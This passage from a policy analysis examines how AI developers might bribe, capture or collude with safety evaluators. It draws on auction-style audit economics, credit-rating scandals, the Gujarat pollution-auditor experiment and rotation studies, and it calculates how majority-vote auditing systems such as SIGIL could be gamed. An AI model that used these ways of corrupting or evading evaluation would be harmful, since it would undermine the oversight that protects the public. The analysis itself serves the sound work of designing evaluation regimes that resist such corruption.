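Reporting pays better in both columns. Unequal bribes also fail, because at least one evaluator would be offered $50 million or less and would prefer the reward. When both report the flaw, the overseer pays no reward, whereas a plain reward large enough to match the stake would cost $100 million.

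Since two auditors are expensive, Kofman and Lawarrée also considered sending the second only some of the times that the first reports nothing wrong. If neither auditor knows who is first, even an unlimited penalty may not prevent bribery. When every auditor expects the others to take bribes, none of them exposes another, so no one pays the penalty.

Their solution is to tell the second auditor its position some of the time, without letting the agent know when. An auditor who sees wrongdoing and knows it is second also knows that the first took a bribe. It can collect a reward for reporting the bribe, and the agent cannot afford to match that reward after paying the first auditor. Suppose the overseer sends a second evaluator half the time and tells it its position in half of those cases. By Kofman and Lawarrée's formulas, a $100 million stake then requires a reward of about $81 million and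 a penalty of about $220 million. Few evaluators could pay such a penalty, but Kofman and Lawarrée suggest that prison or disgrace could replace the fine.

The more serious difficulty for AI is their assumption that auditors never miss anything. If two evaluators each find a flaw with probability 0.7, there is a 42% chance that exactly one of them finds it. If the finder reports it, the other would owe $51 million for an honest mistake. The developer could instead buy the finder's silence for slightly more than the $51 million reward, because no second report would expose the lie. Preventing that would again take a $100 million reward. The overseer could spare honest evaluators by penalizing an evaluator only when records show that it had seen the flaw, but that would not raise the cost of the bribe.

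### When everyone joins the deal

In the table above, both evaluators are $50 million better off if both hide the flaw than if both report it. Each would gain only another $1 million by betraying the other, so a little trust or a promise to share any reward is enough to keep both silent.

Raising the reward solves this only up to a point. Kofman and Lawarrée keep the reward below the $100 million stake because, above it, the developer and an evaluator can gain by reporting the flaw and sharing the reward. They acknowledge that the principal has to prevent auditors from communicating, and that collusion becomes more likely when the same auditors meet repeatedly. They think keeping auditors apart is realistic for a government or large company that can draw on a very large pool of them. But there are few AI evaluators, and many probably know each other.

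Laffont considered collusion between regulators the main weakness of the arguments for separating them, including his own with Martimort. He called it "naive" to assume that they will not collude, and noted that if they collude perfectly, the government might as well have one regulator. His partial remedy is to give regulators different information, which makes it harder for them to agree on terms. He also warned against having supervisors check each other, because they can easily trade favours. Two AI evaluators who review each other's reports could agree to be lenient without any money changing hands.

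The poker game with secret hands can resist collusion among all its players if the dealer is honest and the evaluators all have the same evidence.

### Evaluators who fail together

Three evaluators are harder to bribe than one only if the developer has to win over each one separately. If all three depend on the same donor, pressuring that donor could be enough. If they hire the same contractor to run the decisive test, the developer can bribe the contractor, perhaps for less than $20 million.

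Shared methods also make it more likely that all the evaluators honestly miss the same flaw. Suppose the standard tests cannot reveal one flaw in five, however many evaluators run them. Each evaluator independently finds 87.5% of the other flaws, and so still finds 70% of flaws overall. The chance that all three miss a flaw is then about 20%, compared with 2.7% if their misses were fully independent. Evaluators could share blind spots like this if they all used the same AI model to devise attacks or read test records. A developer that supplied the model might know what the blind spots were.

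Shen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills*, measured how much extra checks help in a related setting. They built SIGIL, a system for vetting "skills", which are packages of instructions and software that people add to AI agents. They ran six auditing methods on 1,079 skills, 779 of them malicious. The best single method missed 5.7% of the malicious skills and rejected no harmless ones. Requiring at least four of the six methods to approve a skill reduced the share of malicious skills missed to 1.5%, but led to 4.5% of the harmless ones being rejected.

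Shen and colleagues then estimated the effect of adding a seventh method and requiring five of the seven to approve. An average method would lower the miss rate to 0.6% but raise wrongful rejections to 15.4%, while a strong one would lower the miss rate to 0.4% without increasing wrongful rejections. They had used automated scanners to help label the skills, so these figures may somewhat overstate the methods' accuracy.

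Evaluators may also put in less effort when they know others are checking. An evaluator that cares about preventing harm raises the chance of catching a flaw by 70 percentage points when it works alone, but by only 6.3 points when two others are searching just as hard, because its work then matters only if both of them miss the flaw. If all three reduce their effort until each finds a flaw a third of the time, together they do no better than one careful evaluator. The overseer can counter this by holding each evaluator responsible for its own misses instead of judging the group.

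### Paying evaluators to agree

An overseer that cannot check a verdict may resort to paying evaluators for agreeing with the majority. SIGIL works partly this way. At least five auditors put down deposits and vote on each skill, and votes from auditors with better records count for more. The skill passes if "safe" votes make up at least 60% of the total. Auditors on the winning side receive a fee capped at a set amount, and those on the losing side pay a fine of twice the cap. If an approved skill later proves malicious, the auditors who approved it pay a fine and lose reputation.

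Shen and colleagues conclude that honest voting is an auditor's best strategy. But they analyze one auditor's choice while the other 19 vote honestly, and they assume that any bribe is smaller than the fine. Under those assumptions, an auditor who votes falsely is always outvoted and loses money.

They also simulated 600 rounds with 15 honest auditors and five malicious ones. Fully honest auditors nearly doubled their money, while those who voted correctly only 30% of the time lost everything. In another simulation, up to 40% of the auditors colluded. These tests show that the system can make a dishonest minority lose money, but not that it can stop a developer from bribing a majority.

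A small bribe may be a fair assumption for a minor piece of software. Suppose the audit fee for a frontier model is $600,000, the top of the estimated range for a basic audit, which makes the fine $1.2 million. A developer with $100 million at stake could offer three of five auditors $10 million each and still make a large profit.

The developer may not need to pay. Suppose it promises $2 million to any auditor who votes "safe" and is outvoted. An auditor who expects "unsafe" to win can now vote "safe", pay the $1.2 million fine, collect the $2 million and end up with $800,000 instead of the $600,000 fee. An auditor who expects "safe" to win will vote "safe" anyway to earn the fee and avoid the fine. An auditor whose vote decides the result earns the fee either way, so a small extra payment can be enough to win that vote. If all five believe the promise, they all vote "safe", nobody is outvoted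 and the developer owes nothing. If every vote counts equally, the most it could owe is $4 million, because at most two "safe" voters can be outvoted.

Fines after the fact make this harder only if they are likely enough. SIGIL gives auditors who voted against a malicious skill 40% of the later fines. With the amounts above, and ignoring reputation, an auditor who expects the other four to approve a bad model still does better by joining them unless the chance of later exposure is above about 58%. An auditor with hard evidence might raise that chance by demanding a new audit, if the new auditors are not part of the deal.

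Paying for agreement can also suppress findings when nobody offers a bribe. Suppose five honest evaluators with equal votes look for a subtle flaw that each has a 30% chance of finding. An evaluator that finds the flaw will be outvoted and fined unless at least two of the other four find it too. The chance of being outvoted is about 65%, so the evaluator would earn more by keeping quiet.

Kofman and Lawarrée's design instead rewards a lone evaluator who can prove the majority wrong. It also makes the developer's promise expensive, because to keep both evaluators silent, the developer would have to pay each one more than the $51 million that evaluator could earn by exposing the other. This protection requires hard evidence, because the overseer must be able to tell which evaluator is right.

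## What changes when developers no longer choose or pay their evaluators?

Using several evaluators offers little protection if the developer picks them all. The developer can look for a lenient one and make the others worry about losing its business. An overseer can end both practices by assigning the evaluators and paying them from a fund the developer does not control. When researchers and a regulator in India tried this, together with checks on the auditors' work, false reports fell by about 80%.

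### Shopping for a lenient evaluator

A developer can benefit from choosing its evaluator even if every evaluator is honest. If five evaluators would each independently find a serious flaw with probability 0.7, there is an 83% chance that at least one would miss it. A developer that can hire them one after another and keep adverse reports private will usually get a clean report to publish. If the overseer picks one of the five at random, the chance of a clean report is only 30%.

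Shopping also encourages evaluators to be lenient, because a reputation for leniency brings in business. This happened with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Rating agencies such as Moody's, S&P and Fitch judge how likely a bond is to default. Since the 1970s, they had been paid mostly by the issuers of the bonds they rated, and an agency typically earned its fee only if it issued the rating. By the mid-2000s, a fast-growing part of their business was rating structured debt, in which banks pool mortgages or other loans and sell slices of the pool with different levels of risk.

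In *Statement and Testimony by Eric Kolchinsky Before the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission*, Kolchinsky (2010) described the pressure at Moody's, where he ran the unit that rated securities backed by subprime mortgages for most of 2007. He managed to refuse just one questionable deal, and the banker took it to another agency and got the two AAA ratings he wanted. Moody's never explicitly told staff to lower their standards, but managers had to justify every deal they lost. The company also granted bankers' requests to keep particular analysts off their deals. Kolchinsky had a grievance because Moody's had moved to demote him after he raised concerns about its ratings, but data from the wider market fit his account.

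Efing and Hau (2015), in *Structured debt ratings*, studied 672 deals from 1999 to 2011, most of them European. They added up the business each issuer gave each agency in the year around a deal, and compared the ratings the same issuer received from different agencies. They allowed for the quality of the underlying loans and for safeguards such as insurance. To put the ratings on one scale, they converted them into the extra interest investors typically demanded on debt with those ratings.

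When an issuer gave an agency about four times as much business (one standard deviation more), the extra interest implied by the agency's ratings was 41% lower, or about 0.06 percentage points instead of 0.10 for an average deal. The effect was larger for complex deals, where leniency is harder to spot, and during the boom of 2004 to 2006.

Efing and Hau interpret this as favouritism towards important clients. Some of it may instead reflect issuers choosing agencies whose methods happened to suit their deals. Both explanations require that issuers can choose their agency.

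### Is it enough to change who pays?

Credit ratings also offer some evidence on how payment affects evaluators. S&P charged investors for its ratings until 1974, when it began charging issuers, as Moody's already did. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) found that S&P rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did before the switch, and that the gap then disappeared. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality, where it had most to gain from pleasing the issuer.

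Higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate, however. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reports that agencies' ratings became relatively more accurate and timely predictors of default after the agencies began charging issuers. One possible reason is that issuers share more information with an agency they are paying. An overseer that takes over payment for AI evaluations should therefore make sure that evaluators keep their access.

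Other payers may also be biased. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes research in which participants' ratings leaned towards the positions held by the investors paying for them, though less so when the rated company had sophisticated investors. Similarly, a large customer that has built its products on an AI model might not want an evaluator to find a serious flaw in it. The payer must either be indifferent to the verdict or be unable to reward the one it prefers.

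### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on changing both who chooses the evaluator and who pays comes from *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a study conducted with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, the state had required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year and reported pollution readings to the regulator.

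Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, and the regulator could ban those who filed false reports. Even with these safeguards, some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800, but plants paid about $480 on average and could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300.

Duflo and colleagues randomly placed 233 of 473 plants under a new system for two years and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

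- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

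Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. For soot and dust from boiler chimneys, auditors there had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, but 59% of the repeat readings were above it. The auditors' numbers also clustered just under the limit, where they would attract little attention:

| Soot and dust readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors' reports | Repeat readings |
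|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The remaining cluster of readings under the limit suggests that some false reporting continued.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. The share of readings these firms reported as within the limit was 18 percentage points lower at plants under the new system. So the improvement did not come simply from attracting more honest firms, or from firms having more money in general, since extra income would have helped them improve their work at all their plants.

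Plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower among plants under the new system, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and capping the highest readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate benefits of $7,300 and costs of $1,300 per plant.

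The share of readings within the limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution. The regulator rarely threatened to close a plant that was slightly over the limit, but it usually took its harshest measures against plants with readings more than ten times the limit, so honest reports changed behaviour where they had consequences. An AI developer that can safely ignore an adverse finding is in much the same position as a plant slightly over the limit.

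### Which part of the package worked?

The experiment cannot separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and repeat readings, because every plant under the new system got all three from the start. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part alone.

The bonus for accuracy began a year later, which provides some evidence of its separate effect. When it began, the pollution levels that auditors reported under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend. This suggests that the bonus helped, but anything else that changed for those auditors at the start of the year could also explain the jump. The repeat readings may also have helped. Late in the experiment, audit firms that had recently had a reading checked became more accurate at plants under the *old* system, presumably because they realised that checks could happen there too.

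Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without checks, an auditor could collect the higher fee and still take a bribe. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with checks. Random assignment without a fixed fee might leave auditors with too little money to do the work, or let them charge a plant heavily for a good report, since the plant could not switch auditors.

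The formula for an evaluator's price supports the same conclusion. The fixed fee raises the income at risk (*w*), and checks raise the chance of losing it (*q*). If an evaluator would lose $5 million in profit on future work from the developer by reporting a flaw, central assignment raises its price by another $5 million.

The results may not fully apply to AI. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, and engineers could repeat a reading with standard equipment. Each plant also had far less than $100 million at stake. Still, reporting improved even though the plants knew who their auditors were and when they would visit, and so could have offered them bribes.

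### How much protection does random assignment give?

Random assignment makes it harder for a developer to win over its evaluator in advance, for example with consulting work or early access to models. Suppose the developer in the $100 million example has to spend $2 million to win over an evaluator this way. If it chooses its own evaluator, it needs to win over only one. If the overseer picks at random from a pool of *N* evaluators, the developer has to win over all of them, at a total of $2*N* million, to be sure of a clean report. If it wins over only one, it has a 1/*N* chance of being assigned that evaluator.

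Each evaluator the developer cultivates adds *S*/*N* to its expected gain, where *S* is the stake and *N* is the number of evaluators in the pool. With five evaluators, each adds $20 million and costs $2 million to cultivate, so the developer would spend $10 million to cultivate all five. Cultivation stops being profitable only when the pool has at least 50 evaluators. Even 50 may be too few, because an evaluator the developer has won over may also be useful in later evaluations.

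Random assignment does not raise the cost of a bribe if the developer can wait until after the draw, when it knows which evaluator to pay. An evaluator that would hide the flaw for $20 million will still do so for $20 million.

The overseer can prevent this by keeping the result of the draw secret. The developer could still promise $20 million to whichever evaluator was drawn, and it would have to pay only that one. But it would have to make the offer to everyone in the pool, and any of them could report it.

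For example, if each evaluator has an independent 20% chance of reporting an offer, a developer that approaches one known evaluator has an 80% chance of going unreported. If the evaluator is instead drawn secretly from a pool of five, the developer has to approach all five to be sure of reaching the right one, and its chance of going unreported falls to 33%. The penalty needed to make attempted bribery unprofitable falls from $320 million to about $39 million.

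| Evaluators in the pool | Cost of cultivating all of them | Chance of success after cultivating one | Chance that somebody reports an offer made to all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $6 million | 33% | 49% |
| 5 | $10 million | 20% | 67% |
| 10 | $20 million | 10% | 89% |
| 50 | $100 million | 2% | Over 99.9% |

For many AI evaluations, the realistic pool of evaluators is small, as in the top rows of this table, especially when the danger is specialised, such as help with biological weapons. Excluding evaluators that have recently worked for the developer shrinks the pool further. With a pool of three, a developer also gets the same evaluator about once every three evaluations, so the two can still build a relationship.

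Keeping the evaluator's identity secret from the developer is also difficult. An evaluator that only needs to send questions to a model could do so through the overseer's account. But one that needs to interview staff or read internal records has to reveal itself, and an embedded evaluator may work alongside the developer's employees for months. In those cases, the overseer can at least announce the assignment as late as possible, giving the developer less time to make an offer before testing begins.

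### When colluders cannot tell betrayal from bad luck

Random assignment can also undermine a secret deal by making it harder to tell whether a partner kept a promise. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (Xing and Brian, 2026) showed this in a model of peer review at large computer science conferences. Reviewers bid for the papers they want, and software assigns papers using the bids and each reviewer's expertise. Some reviewers now recruit strangers online, agreeing to bid on each other's papers and give them inflated scores.

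Writing an inflated review takes effort and risks punishment, and the reviewer's reward depends entirely on what the partner writes about a different paper. In a single round, each partner would therefore do better by breaking the deal. The deal can last only if they expect to meet again and can punish a partner who cheats.

Because bids are secret, a colluder whose partner does not end up reviewing the paper cannot tell whether the partner bid and lost or never bid. Suppose each reviewer ends the partnership after *k* such failures in a row. If a genuine bid succeeds with probability *ρ*, a loyal partner will fail *k* times in a row with probability (1 − *ρ*)^*k*. A small *k* therefore ends many partnerships through bad luck, while a large *k* lets a cheat collect inflated reviews for many rounds without bidding.

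In Xing and Brian's simulation, colluding reviewers who combined several ways of avoiding detection were assigned the paper they wanted 67.3% of the time. At that rate, they could deter their partners from cheating them by waiting three to five rounds before ending a partnership, with at most a 10% risk of dropping a loyal partner. When the software capped the probability of any one match and assigned papers partly at random, the success rate fell to 31.1%. Colluders then had to wait seven rounds to limit the risk to 10%, but waiting more than five no longer deterred cheating, so no waiting period did both. Honest reviewers' assignments kept 96.8% of their original match quality.

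Xing and Brian advise conferences to publish the cap, because it disrupts colluders' policing of each other only if they know how often a genuine bid fails. An overseer of AI could similarly publish the rules of the draw but not its result. But the evidence comes from a simulation, and Xing and Brian had to assume values for things no conference discloses, such as how much an inflated review is worth to its author.

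The closest parallel in AI evaluation is a developer's promise of future work in return for hiding a flaw. If developers could request particular evaluators but a lottery partly decided who was chosen, an evaluator that hid a flaw and then got no contract would not know whether the developer had broken its promise or the lottery had picked someone else. Evaluators would therefore have less reason to trust such promises. The lottery would not help against cash bribes, because an evaluator can easily see whether it has been paid.

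### Who could assign evaluators and pay them?

Developers could be required to pay a levy into a fund that pays evaluators at set rates, whatever they report. Developers would still bear the cost, but no developer could raise or cut its own evaluator's pay. Fifty evaluations a year at $1 million each would cost $50 million, which a 0.1% levy on combined revenue of $50 billion would cover.

A government body could instead employ the evaluators directly, or a licensed intermediary could run the draw and hold the money. The United States considered an intermediary for credit ratings after the financial crisis. According to *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)*, a summary by the law firm Chapman and Cutler, Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to study a system in which a public utility or an industry's self-regulatory body would assign agencies to rate structured debt. The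 SEC had to introduce this system unless it found a better alternative. The law firm Orrick reported that in December 2012 the SEC set out three options and recommended a roundtable to discuss them. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no market in which someone other than the audited company hired the auditor.

Governments do carry out some safety checks themselves, though. In 2024, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine auditing regimes, mostly American, in fields including aviation, nuclear cybersecurity, medical software, radio devices and company accounts. They distinguished four kinds of auditor:

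| Auditor | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public body | Independence, and legal powers to get access | Slow to add staff or change direction |
| Outside expert appointed by a public body | Specialised skill, and a reason to do good work to be chosen again | Slow tendering, and access may need security clearance |
| Auditor chosen by the company | Flexible capacity | A reason to be lenient to be chosen again |
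| The company's own staff | Full access and knowledge of the product | Loyalty to the company |

Public bodies did more of the auditing where failures could be catastrophic, risks were poorly understood, auditors needed sensitive information, or there were only a few large companies to check. Private auditors did most of the auditing of radio devices and company accounts, where there is far more to audit and the methods are more standardised.

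Stein and colleagues turned this pattern into three steps for choosing an auditor. The overseer asks how critical the audit is, asks who has the capacity to do it or could build that capacity efficiently, and then chooses the kind of auditor that fits. For AI, they recommend that public bodies take part directly when testing for critical dangers requires privileged access to a model. Private auditors under public supervision could check company governance, most security measures and results on standard tests.

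Their comparison describes how industries divide the work, not how well each arrangement performs. They assume that a regime works better when its auditors suit the risks, and an industry's arrangement may owe as much to history as to good design. Still, the comparison shows that aviation and nuclear power already rely heavily on public auditors, which makes it hard to argue that independent assignment is impractical for every dangerous technology.

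### What could go wrong?

A lottery may select an evaluator without the right skills. Suppose one evaluator in a pool of five specialises in biological risks and would find 90% of serious biological flaws, while the others would find 50%. If all five were equally likely to be selected, the chosen evaluator would find 58% on average. Giving the specialist a 60% chance of selection raises this to 74%, but the developer would then know which evaluator to try to win over. The overseer could instead hold a separate draw for each kind of risk among the evaluators qualified to test for it, though each of those pools would be even smaller. Where evaluators need a long time to learn a developer's systems, Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year.

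Guaranteed work can also make evaluators complacent, because an evaluator that gets the same share however well it performs has little reason to invest in better methods. The overseer therefore has to check quality and remove poor performers from the pool. In Gujarat, the repeat readings made this possible.

Public bodies may not have enough capable staff. Based on the size of the industry in 2024, Stein and colleagues roughly estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the United States could need hundreds of people for AI auditing, with up to a dozen working on a single threat. Brundage and colleagues' estimate of the worldwide workforce is about the same size, so one government could need most of it. Stein and colleagues suggest keeping a pool of accredited experts from universities and companies whom the government can call on quickly. Many of these experts will have worked for developers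 or hope to, so the overseer would have to check them for conflicts of interest.

Finally, developers gain a reason to influence whoever assigns the evaluators. A developer that succeeds can get a lenient evaluator without having to bribe one. A government that assigns evaluators may need little persuading if it wants its own country's AI companies to succeed or uses their models itself. It could also assign the harshest evaluators to a company it wanted to punish.

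A draw that outsiders can verify afterwards would make this kind of interference harder, and a levy fixed in law for several years would make it harder to threaten the fund. But developers could also lobby over who gets into the pool. If four of the five licensed evaluators are lenient, a fair draw will pick a lenient one 80% of the time.

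## Does rotating evaluators prevent collusion?

An evaluator picked by lottery can still take payment to withhold its findings once it has the job. But the deal would be illegal, so neither side could sue the other for breaking it. Tirole argued that such bargains often hold anyway because the two sides expect to deal with each other again. An overseer can weaken that expectation by replacing evaluators regularly.

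### How much can a developer credibly promise?

Suppose a developer asks an evaluator to hide a flaw now in return for a reward later. Once the evaluator has filed a clean report, the developer could save money by not paying. It will keep its word only if breaking it would cost more than the reward, because the evaluator would never cooperate again. The largest reward it can credibly promise is

*B* = *s* × *δ*/(1 − *δ*),

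where *s* is what the evaluator's continued cooperation is worth to the developer each year, and *δ* (a small delta), the discount factor, is the value today of a dollar due in a year. If *s* is $10 million and *δ* is 0.9, the developer can credibly promise up to $90 million.

If the overseer replaces the evaluator with probability *r* each year, the developer can count on future cooperation only if the evaluator is still there, so *δ* becomes *δ*(1 − *r*). With a 50% chance of replacement, the largest credible promise falls to about $8 million. An evaluator whose price is $20 million could trust a large enough promise without rotation, but not at this replacement rate.

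| Chance of replacement each year | Average stay | Largest credible promise |
|---|---|---|
| None | Permanent | $90 million |
| 10% | 10 years | $43 million |
| 14% | 7 years | $34 million |
| 33% | 3 years | $15 million |
| 50% | 2 years | $8 million |
| 100% | 1 year | Nothing |

Rotation does nothing to stop a developer from paying an evaluator when the evaluator files the report, because neither has to trust the other. Trust matters when one side has to go first, because an evaluator paid in advance could keep the money and report the flaw anyway. Future contracts and jobs come after the report, so the evaluator has to trust the developer to provide them. Rotation therefore works best against these favours, which Tirole thought were the most common kind.

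If both sides were purely selfish, a fixed end date would prevent collusion even better than random replacement. Neither would have a reason to keep a promise after their last deal, so that deal would fail. They would then have no reason to keep promises in the deal before it, and so on back to the first. But people often cooperate anyway. Tirole cites work by Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson showing that cooperation can survive a known end date when each party is unsure what the other is like.

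### Do evaluators become easier to corrupt with age?

Before Tirole, economists mostly treated long relationships as an advantage, because the parties learn more about each other and have less reason to exploit each other. Tirole pointed out that a supervisor and an agent can use the same advantages against the principal. He thought this helped explain why France has corps of civil servants who move between organisations, and why firms hire consultants who cost more and know less than their own staff. These practices are indirect evidence at best, since firms also hire consultants for their expertise.

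Tirole doubted that a long relationship between the evaluator and the *overseer* would usually offset this. The developer knows roughly what there was to find, so it can tell whether the evaluator kept its side of the bargain. The overseer sees only the reports and would need a very long time to learn from them whether the evaluator was loyal.

*The Life Cycle of Regulatory Agencies* (Martimort, 1999) models capture that grows out of repeated dealings between an agency and an interest group. According to *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2021), Martimort wanted to explain why regulation becomes less efficient over time. In the model, the long-run outcome depends on how much the government, the agency and the firm care about the future, and on what each knows.

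Martimort also partly answers the complaint that most models of collusion assume secret transfers are costly without explaining why. If the cost comes from the difficulty of relying on an unenforceable promise, it can change as a relationship develops. Suppose each side payment loses half its value when a developer and an evaluator first meet, but only a fifth once they trust each other. The reward needed to protect the $100 million finding would then rise from $50 million to $80 million, so a contract that prevented collusion in the first year might not do so in the tenth.

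### Experiments with bribes

In 1998, the German government ordered regular staff rotation in sensitive parts of its administration. *Staff Rotation* (Abbink, 1999; journal version 2004) tested the idea in a laboratory in Bonn. One player, the firm, could offer an official up to 9 talers, the experiment's currency, and the official received triple the amount sent. The official then chose between an honest decision and a corrupt one. The corrupt decision earned the firm an extra 20 talers but cost the official 6 and each of 16 other players 3. Accepting a bribe also carried a 0.3% risk that both players would lose all their earnings from the game.

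In an earlier experiment, 18 fixed pairs had played this game for 30 rounds. Abbink had 54 new players play it, also for 30 rounds, but rematched them at random each round. The average offer fell from 2.93 talers to 1.65, and the share of rounds with a corrupt decision fell from 43.3% to 14.3%. Officials received fewer and smaller offers, and were less likely to reciprocate the offers they did receive.

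Knowing that the game would end after 30 rounds did not stop players in the fixed pairs from cooperating. They made corrupt decisions in more than two-fifths of the rounds. Rotation did not eliminate corruption either.

Rotation would probably work less well in AI evaluation than it did in the experiment. Abbink rematched each firm among only three officials, so a firm met each official about every third round but could not tell which one it was facing. A developer dealing with three evaluation organisations would know which one had done it a favour.

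Later experiments also found less corruption under rotation, though not always for the same reason. *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020) studied officials who had committed to returning the favour for any bribe they took. Rotation did not change how many firms offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer of them. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, bribed officials in both countries returned the favour less often when they dealt with strangers. German firms anticipated this and offered bribes less often.

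### What a successor might find

Rotation can also improve honesty because a new person may discover what the previous one hid. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini studied this in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (2008, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2010), using a multinational bank's records on 100 loan officers and 1,248 corporate borrowers in Argentina. Each officer recommended how much to lend to a firm and rated its risk every month on a scale of 1 to 5. Bank policy recommended that an officer stay with a firm for no more than three years.

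During the first two years, officers' ratings became more optimistic and less informative. By the end of the second year, firms rated 2 were no more likely to default than firms rated 1, after allowing for the ratings other banks gave them. By the end of the third year, when a handover was likely, firms rated 2 were 28 percentage points more likely to default. Officers' ratings became more accurate even for firms they ended up keeping, so the prospect of a handover was enough to improve accuracy.

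Career records suggest why. An officer who downgraded a firm in the third year went on to manage about 15% fewer firms. If a successor exposed the problem instead, the drop was two to four times as large. A new officer could report bad news in the first six months without harming their career.

Hertzberg and colleagues studied loan officers who hid loans that reflected badly on their own judgement, not officers who took bribes. Similarly, an AI evaluator that has cleared one model may be reluctant to find a flaw in the next if this would reveal that it missed the flaw the first time. The prospect of a successor also makes a bribed evaluator more likely to be caught. If an evaluator has $10 million in pay at risk and no moral objections, raising the probability of detection from 0.2 to 0.5 raises the smallest bribe it would accept from $2 million to $5 million. This helps, but would not stop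 a developer with $100 million at stake.

Officers were honest near the scheduled handover and least informative in the middle of their term. An overseer that could replace an evaluator at any time might spread the pressure to be honest more evenly, but the bank's records can't be used to test this because its handovers followed a predictable schedule.

Rotation can also blur responsibility. In *Costs of Job Rotation*, Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020) argued that loan officers may neglect work that a successor will finish, because the bank may be unable to tell which of them was at fault. They found that rotation could hurt performance where decisions relied on soft information. An overseer of AI could make responsibility clearer by requiring evaluators to record what they tested and what they left undone.

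### Auditors and nuclear inspectors

Financial auditing has the most experience with compulsory rotation. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the lead partner on a listed company's audit to step down after five years, but the company can keep the same audit firm. The European Union also limits how long the firm can stay, generally to ten years, although member states can allow extensions.

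The evidence on auditors is mixed. In a laboratory experiment by Dopuch, King and Schwartz (2001), people playing auditors were less willing to issue biased reports when they had to rotate. But Myers, Myers and Omer (2003) found that American companies' reported earnings appeared more reliable the longer an auditor had stayed. Troubled companies may change auditors more often, which could explain part of that pattern. That is less of a concern in Italy, where companies have long been required to change audit firms. Cameran and colleagues (2015) found that the quality of audited earnings there was lower in the first three years after a change than later. A new auditor may be more independent but understand the company less well.

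The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) faces a similar trade-off with its resident inspectors, who work full-time at the sites they oversee. In 2005, inspectors at power reactors could stay at one site for up to seven years (NRC, 2005). Under the NRC's *Fuel Cycle Resident Inspection Program* (2026), the limit for inspectors at certain nuclear fuel plants is now ten years, up from seven. If average stays equaled these limits, the change would raise the largest credible promise in the earlier example from $34 million to $43 million.

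In addition to the limit, the NRC requires inspectors to spend at least a week each year inspecting another site, and they should not normally return to a plant they have left. The NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* also instructs managers to observe each permanent inspector at work at least once a year, if practicable, and to record the inspector's objectivity in an annual review. Hostility to a plant counts as a failure of objectivity, as favouritism does. These rules reflect a regulator's judgement about how to balance familiarity against independence, but they are not evidence that the balance is right.

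### What rotation would cost in AI evaluation

An evaluator that needs six months to learn a developer's systems would spend half of a one-year term doing so, but only a sixth of a three-year term. The learning time is probably short for an evaluator that runs standard tests through an ordinary connection. It is much longer for an embedded evaluator, who has to learn which internal records exist and which employees to ask.

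A handover can preserve some of this knowledge. At the fuel plants, the NRC aims for about three months of overlap between inspectors, and charges the plant only for the time the newcomer spends on direct inspection. An AI evaluation fund could pay for the overlap so neither evaluator has to rush. But an outgoing evaluator with something to hide could use the handover to steer its successor away from the problem. The overseer could ask the newcomer for an independent review within the first six months, the same stage at which the loan officers had the least to lose by reporting bad news.

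The shortage of evaluators limits how often they can rotate. Suppose five organisations take turns evaluating a developer for a year each. Each returns every five years, so its relationship with the developer doesn't end. With the same $10 million surplus and discount factor, the developer can still credibly promise about $14 million. If the overseer copied the NRC's rule against returning to the same site, it would run out of organisations after five years with one-year terms, or after 15 years with three-year terms.

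Rotation also regularly leaves evaluators looking for their next job, which the developer may offer. In De Chiara and Schwarz's model, a long-lived firm faces a new expert in every period. Later experts can't learn from a secret bribe whether the firm keeps its word, but they can see from the jobs it gives earlier experts that it rewards leniency, so nobody has to make an explicit deal. The firm can also say that it hired the expert for their skill.

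In the earlier example, a developer that refused to reward one evaluator would lose the cooperation of every later evaluator. The largest reward it could credibly promise would return to $90 million, however often the overseer rotated evaluators. Evaluators would be less exposed to such promises if they had a secure job to move on to. Tirole thought the French civil servants owed their independence to job security as well as mobility.

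### Should people, teams or organisations rotate?

Replacing a researcher whom the developer has befriended is enough to break that relationship. It doesn't help if the developer has promised the researcher's employer a contract or early access to models, because the employer can still collect the reward after assigning someone else.

| Who rotates | Deals it disrupts | What can survive | Knowledge lost |
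|---|---|---|---|
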